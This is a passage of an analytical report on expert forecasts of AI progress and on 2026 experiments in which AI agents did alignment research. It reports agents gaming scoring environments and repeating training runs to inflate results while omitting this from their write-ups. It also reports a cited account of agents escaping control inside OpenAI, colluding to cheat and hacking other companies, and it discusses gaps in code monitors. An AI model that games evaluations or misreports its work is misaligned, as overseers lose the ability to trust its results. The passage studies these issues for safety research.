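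For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, meant something like more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the definition of consensus, which required most experts to choose the median itself. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts answered 5, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if hardly anyone answered 3.

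The experts often expected similar levels of harm but disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. This disagreement was larger for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that, unlike cybercrime, these risks have no historical record to guide estimates.

On average, experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took pragmatic precautions. The experts' comments show that their views of this risk differed widely. Some thought AI has no goals of its own, and one said any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". Others thought misalignment was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic. One expert observed that researchers have no unified theory of how an AI comes to have goals.

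The published results give the panel's final answers but do not compare rounds, so they do not show whether the disagreement about catastrophe had narrowed since September. The experts received numbers and reasons together, so even a comparison could not separate the effects of the two. The organisers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

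Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what the questions meant, and a panel can't resolve a disagreement about the world until its members are answering the same question. The organisers deliberately kept their description of pragmatic precautions short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. When the experts said who was responsible for addressing risks to AI welfare, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

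Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and they suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve them. The 2023 project on AI risk gives this only modest support, since eight weeks of argument barely changed the sceptics' views.

In a policy Delphi, organisers set out to find disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one run in mid-2024 with 29 European experts on AI governance. The organisers used the first of two rounds to find the issues that divided the experts most, such as gaps in the European Union's rules and whether Europe needs an industrial policy for AI. The experts judged whether proposals were desirable and whether they were feasible, and explained their answers in writing. Readers can therefore tell who disliked a proposal and who would welcome it but didn't think it would work.

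None of these studies asked whether AI could do the research needed to align its successors. Saeri and colleagues came closest by asking about misalignment, but they did not ask which precautions would work. Two of their experts could both have put the risk at 9%, one because they expected automated researchers to solve most of the problem and the other because they expected governments to restrict the most dangerous models.

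## Expert panels and published changes of mind, 2025 and 2026

Panellists in a Delphi study learn mainly from each other, and the study usually ends before anyone can see who was right. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that will question experts repeatedly for three years while AI keeps improving. Over the next year and a half, AI advanced faster than most people had forecast, most visibly in mathematics. The period is a natural experiment because many people with published views received the same surprising news.

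That news could change people's beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, or about whether anyone can align it. Someone can come to expect powerful AI ten years sooner without changing their view of alignment.

### The LEAP panel

The institute calls its project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that 339 experts took part and that participants typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

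In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey for the first time, and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panellist divided their probability among the levels, which gives an average expected level.

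| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% rose by more than a level, meaning they expected more of AI than before, and 11% fell by more than a level.

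The institute gave no reasons for the shift when it announced the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier LEAP survey, forecasters who agreed on AI's direction often disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed the boom in data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff. A small change in the panel's average could hide similar disagreements.

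Despite its title, the report compared the surveys on a question about AI's importance, not about dates. The spring survey also included a question about AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at most of their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The definitions and participants have changed since then, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AI later than experts do.

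The AGI question is about what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already found that the institute misreported another question that depended on panellists' opinions, and the institute revised its first report.

The spring survey closed on 11 May, months before the most striking results in mathematics, so its answers don't reflect much of the surprise those results caused. Some of its forecasts already looked slow. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI would complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours (3 hours 24 minutes). While the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

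### Who underestimated AI

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

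| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
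| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts had been more hopeful than the AI researchers, and had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to, by 2040.

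Todd explains his mistakes in unusual detail. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If each step of progress doubles a low score, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will next reach 8%, but he had assumed equal additions, which would give 6%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He also admits that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is a belief about what AI can do rather than about how to extrapolate a trend.

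Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them were wrong because of the same surprise, as in the 2022 tournament. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

The same news can also move people in opposite directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress seemed astonishingly fast to most forecasters, but it was slower than Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that both men moved their AGI forecasts to later dates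 during 2025, then to earlier dates in 2026.

### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known people arguing that AI would take longer. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

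He credits three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics. He argues that current AI is extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers others can check, and that these matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proving a long list of conjectures is only part of the job. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works better than the old one, and they can find out by trying it. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions, but doesn't think AI needs that ability to speed up its own development.

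Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel keeps his old reason for caution, that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. He changed his mind about how much these missing abilities would delay the automation of AI research.

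Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the three Mechanize founders who called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. He looked at the same developments and kept a much later date for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil's median is 2040. He mainly doubts whether AI can improve itself very far with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gives a 10–20% chance that such a feedback loop will produce an enormous acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

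Both men regard this as a fairly small difference, and in Bayesian terms it is. If Erdil is at 20% and Kokotajlo at 50%, the acceleration would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Three more years of data on the speed of AI progress would not settle two other disagreements between them, about how AIs far more numerous and capable than people would treat them and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

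### An hour of argument at Harvard

Patel credits debate as well as events, and their effects are hard to separate when both happen over several months. A study of a public discussion at Harvard separates them better, because AI itself did not change between the study's two surveys. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after the discussion. Soares gave a short talk about his book with Yudkowsky, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions.

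The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
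| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates less, which is reasonable because hearing an argument again gives little new information. But if the arguments had persuaded them the first time, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. They may also have known the counterarguments, or an earlier rise may have worn off. Kestin and Soares surveyed people immediately after the event, so their results can't show how long the newcomers' change lasted.

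The apparent reversal among experts is based on two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded to Kestin's counterargument that language models could be easier to align because they learn from human writing. They acknowledge, however, that the group is too small for firm conclusions. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with its author, who co-wrote the study.

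Most researchers in the bootstrapping dispute are like those in the bottom rows of the table. They have known the main arguments for years, so new evidence is more likely to change their minds than another debate.

### Whether earlier dates changed views of alignment

An earlier date for powerful AI can raise someone's estimate of the risk even if their view of alignment stays the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures and considers only these two scenarios, raising their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%, even if they had learned nothing about how hard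 alignment is.

Paul Christiano seems to have changed his mind mostly about timing. In 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. By November 2026 he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Two months earlier, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had attributed his concern to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment". The word "continued" suggests that he had thought alignment was difficult all along. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026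 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

Christiano still seems to rely on a version of bootstrapping. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. His estimate for the whole effort could be higher than for any one approach. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. Approaches that all depend on the same AI researchers probably wouldn't be independent, though.

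His earlier dates have affected what he wants companies to do. He thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down to work on alignment, a rival could steal its methods and get ahead. Bootstrapping requires that developers can slow down when alignment research falls behind, so shorter timelines can make the plan less promising even for someone who is just as hopeful about the research itself.

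Hardly anyone seems to have published a change of mind about AI-assisted alignment. Leike's is the clearest case, and it came from automated audits of models' behaviour rather than from a new forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger, who writes online as evhub, was also impressed by the models of 2025 but drew a more cautious conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned and says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about future models. He and Leike largely agree about the systems they can test and disagree mainly about how far that evidence extends to future ones.

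The advances in mathematics are poor evidence on this question because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about judgements that people can't check reliably. Participants in the 2023 collaboration had likewise expected such results to barely change their estimates of the risk.

The summer of 2026 did bring evidence about alignment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, worked together to cheat on tasks and were hacking other companies by July. Anyone who, like Leike, became more hopeful because models behaved well in audits should now be somewhat less hopeful, regardless of when they expect superintelligence.

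## Experiments in which AI does alignment research

In 2026, researchers began to test directly whether AI can do alignment research. In two studies at Anthropic, Claude agents outperformed human researchers on alignment problems that had a numerical score. In a Princeton-led study, agents failed to answer two open-ended research questions, one of them relevant to AI safety. Epoch AI then found that agents fell far short of a human-invented training method, even though they had a score to guide them.

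These four studies are the most direct evidence so far about bootstrapping, but both sides could have expected many of the results.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People who train an AI more capable than themselves will be its weak teachers. Researchers can imitate this by having a small model teach a larger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI agents could find better methods for this kind of teaching. Leike was on the team.

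The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. The student, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, had to learn from those labels. The agents' goal was to raise the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

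The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. In the earlier example, the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example, the humans' student would score 64.6% and the agents' student 79.4%.

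The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before a large one.

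The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, together they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Other datasets were a harder test. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned method had reached about half that. The second method the researchers tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's existing knowledge, which was much more limited for code.

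The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production". Both The Decoder and Anthropic's summary call the method the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97, so the trial is weak evidence about the best method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's own preferences too crudely, but they acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

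The agents also exploited the scoring. On mathematics, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones.

### Ten known failures

Anthropic's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

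For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. To compute the score, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of these shares so that an agent could not neglect a difficult benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 60% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

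In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the automated audits. This is better evidence of real improvement than the April results, because an agent that had only learned to pass its own benchmarks should have done badly on the others.

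The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it looks. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not test or revise it. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But on three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

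Starting from human ideas did not help the agents either. In 30 runs, each agent received one researcher's idea and had to try it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. Giving five agents five different human ideas also did not help.

This is some evidence that people no longer need to suggest methods for problems of this kind. But people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and every agent began with a survey of published research. The agents were mostly improving on known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same established technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

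The researchers had made the scoring harder to exploit than in April. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before it ran. A second check after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from those 39 attempts. However, Opus 4.8 was the model behind both the agents and the monitor, so the monitor may have missed mistakes that it would also make.

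The last experiment came closest to a round of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

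That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the final score, so this result lacks the independent check that the smaller models had. The researchers did not test whether any of the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

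### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what counted as progress instead of giving them a score to work towards. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked people who had written the papers to grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

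A team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked the question relevant to safety, which was whether people can break a model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. A model's persona can affect how often it cheats or takes unauthorised actions. The other question was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables have changed in character.

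Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the human researchers' early ideas, but abandoned them after small, poorly designed tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

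The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewer that had approved early drafts. If AI is better at spotting bad research than at avoiding it, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. But these two papers can't show whether the agents' own reviewer could tell good research from bad, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

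The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But when the team repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they do show that competent engineering does not guarantee good research.

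David Africa (2026), one of the graders, had written in March 2026 in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI was rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research. He thought the main bottleneck was turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones mattered, and that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. The agents' failure roughly fits his forecast, though he graded the paper on personas himself and people gave these agents their questions.

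### A stronger human rival

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) suggests that having a score doesn't fully determine whether agents succeed. Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. This was research on making AI more capable, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

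GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training down. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seems to have achieved that gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's models can do.

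Both agents overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Suppose a method has no effect, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which can look like a discovery. The transcripts show that both agents knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them.

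Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial, unacknowledged reimplementation of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Since these models already had the idea, Owen and Bye conclude that both inventing ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

Agents had a score to improve in all three studies, so the strength of the human baseline probably explains part of the difference in results. Anthropic compared its agents with a week of human tuning in one study and with untested proposals in the other. Epoch AI compared agents with a published method that its inventors had already tested. Beating a quick human attempt is only a first step, because an automated alignment researcher would eventually have to do better than people's best finished work.

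### How each side reads the results

Optimists can point out that AI is already automating measurable alignment research cheaply. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid its human participants $150 an hour. In its April summary, Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. The main bottleneck would then be designing experiments whose results people can trust.

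In 2025, Carlsmith had also expected automation to begin this way, with testable research helping to automate the rest. The April experiment suggests one way it could help. If agents found a generally effective method for weak teachers to train strong students, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy research, starting from people's imperfect judgements. It would be hard to know whether the method had worked, because nobody has the correct labels needed to calculate a PGR on a fuzzy task.

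Pessimists can reply that they never disputed AI's ability to do the measurable part of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about hard-to-supervise tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* accepts this distinction and presents its ten problems as safer to automate because benchmarks, rather than people's judgement, show whether a method works. More successes on such problems would therefore not answer Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

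The pessimists' reply would be stronger if they had all made this distinction before the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues published their argument in May 2026, before the August study but a month after the April one. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI could do no useful alignment research should now change their mind.

Some pessimists also doubt that the measurable part of alignment research is as separate from the conceptual part as Carlsmith hopes. One reader of his essay objected that conceptual progress is essential even in ordinary science. The study by Kirgis and colleagues supports this objection, since the agents could run hundreds of experiments but chose poor ones and drew conclusions that did not follow. In reply to another comment, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

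The August study contains a similar concession. Its agents could try a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### How far the results should move each side

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one claim over another. Here it is the probability of the result if bootstrapping would work, divided by its probability if bootstrapping would fail. Bayes' rule then gives:

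odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that bootstrapping would work divided by the chance that it would not. An optimist who puts the chance at 80% has odds of 4, and a pessimist who puts it at 20% has odds of 0.25. If both think the agents had a 90% chance of beating people on scored problems whether or not bootstrapping would eventually work, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither should change their estimate, however impressive the result.

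The table applies the same rule to four results from these studies. The probabilities are invented, and each row starts again from 80% and 20%.

| Result | Chance if bootstrapping would work | Chance if it would fail | Likelihood ratio | Optimist moves from 80% to | Pessimist moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents beat people at research with a score | 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Human starting ideas do not help the agents | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% | 27% |
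| Experts reject the agents' answers to both open questions | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 75% | 16% |
| Agents find new ways to exploit the scoring after repairs | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 73% | 14% |

If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.75, which would leave the optimist at 75% and the pessimist at 16%, still 59 points apart. These figures depend on the assumed probabilities, and the two sides may well disagree about those. For example, an optimist might say that agents from mid-2026 were bound to fail at open-ended research and that their successors will soon improve, which would make the third ratio close to 1.

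The result in the second row should have surprised pessimists who think agents depend on human research taste. The August methods' success on unseen benchmarks should also have surprised any of them who expected agents only to learn the tests. In April, the agents made many research directions work that the researchers had expected to fail, so even Leike's team had reason to become more hopeful about this kind of research.

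The exploits weaken the case for optimism, because Leike's proposals rely on developers being able to make scores hard to cheat, and in April his own team failed to foresee the agents' tricks or to stop them with repairs. The stricter scoring in August worked better, which partly restores that case. But the inflated results in the Epoch AI study are evidence against trusting agents' reports without checking each one.

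Kirgis and colleagues provide the best record of who was surprised, because they surveyed 12 collaborators before sharing any results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were unsurprising. They favor someone who forecast 10% over someone who forecast 60%, but only by 2.25 to 1, the ratio of the 90% and 40% chances those two gave to rejection. The engineering was a bigger surprise. Nine of the 11 who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed nearly all of the engineering without help.

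Seven of 11 also expected the agents to cherry-pick their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the evidence, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. Agents in the Epoch AI study did the opposite. Both studies included GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. It honestly reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables, but it inflated its results in the Epoch AI study. A model that reports honestly on one research task may therefore not do so on another.

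The agents' failure to match the human training method doesn't clearly count for or against bootstrapping. It makes a capable automated researcher seem further off, but it also suggests that AI will take longer to speed up capabilities research, which would give alignment researchers more time. A pessimist who mainly fears a rapid takeoff could reasonably find it reassuring. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the shadow evaluations by the team that ran them, adds that limits on computing power or real-world data could slow AI progress even if agents learn to do open-ended research.

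Any such reassurance may be brief. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newer models have already overtaken the agents used in all four studies, so the reported failures may go out of date sooner than the successes.

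None of the four studies tested the most promising shared crux, whether people can recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced themselves. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. This supports Leike's view that recognising a good idea is easier than coming up with one, but Wen and colleagues had a score to help them. Kirgis and colleagues had no score, but their graders had already worked out their own answers.

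## How a study of the bootstrapping dispute could be designed

Optimists and pessimists would have learned more from the 2026 experiments if they had agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. The five-step design proposed here would have them do that, and it combines methods that researchers have already tried on related disputes.

1. Both sides accept one written plan for bootstrapping and one definition of success.
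2. Each participant splits their credence in success into conditional probabilities, following the points of dispute.
3. Both sides propose questions that will have answers within two years.
4. Each participant states how likely every answer is and what they would believe after learning it.
5. The organisers rank the questions by VOI and VOD, pay for the best experiments, and publish the promised changes of mind.

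The 2023 collaboration on AI risk had 22 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raises the possibility that a smaller group would do better if its members worked particularly well together and had researchers to support them. Six optimists and six pessimists might be enough for a study of the bootstrapping dispute, with an arbiter whom both groups trust.

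### One plan and one definition of success

Two people may disagree about bootstrapping because they are imagining different plans. For example, one may picture a developer that stops for six months before each handover, while the other pictures a developer racing its rivals. The outline by Bowkis and colleagues would be a good first draft of a shared plan, since they based it partly on proposals by Leike and Carlsmith. It is rough, so the participants would need to add how capable the first agent is, how large each step is, and how much AI labour the developer intends to spend on alignment. They would still disagree about whether a real company would keep to that intention.

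The participants would need to define success with similar care. Success could mean that the developer deploys a non-scheming AI that is better than the best humans at all kinds of research. Failure could be open, in which case the developer stops, or hidden, in which case it deploys a scheming AI. Two pessimists might both put the chance of success at 20%, but the one who expects mostly open failures might think the plan worth trying, while the one who expects mostly hidden failures would want to prevent it. The participants would also have to decide how to count cases where a rival builds superintelligence before the developer has finished.

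### Splitting the credence

In the second step, each participant estimates the chance that the first point of dispute goes well, then the chance that the second goes well if the first has, and so on. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance of success without assuming that the points are independent. An optimist at 80% and a pessimist at 20% might give these invented answers:

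| Chance that the point goes well, if those above it have | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous | 95% | 80% |
| People can check the research | 95% | 40% |
| People find and correct the errors that matter | 97% | 85% |
| There is enough time | 95% | 85% |
| Companies spend enough AI labour on alignment | 96% | 87% |
| All five (the product) | 80% | 20% |

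If the pessimist adopted the optimist's 95% for checking and kept their own other answers, their credence in success would rise from 20% to 48%. Adopting the optimist's figure for time instead would raise it only to 22%, so this pair should look for questions about checking.

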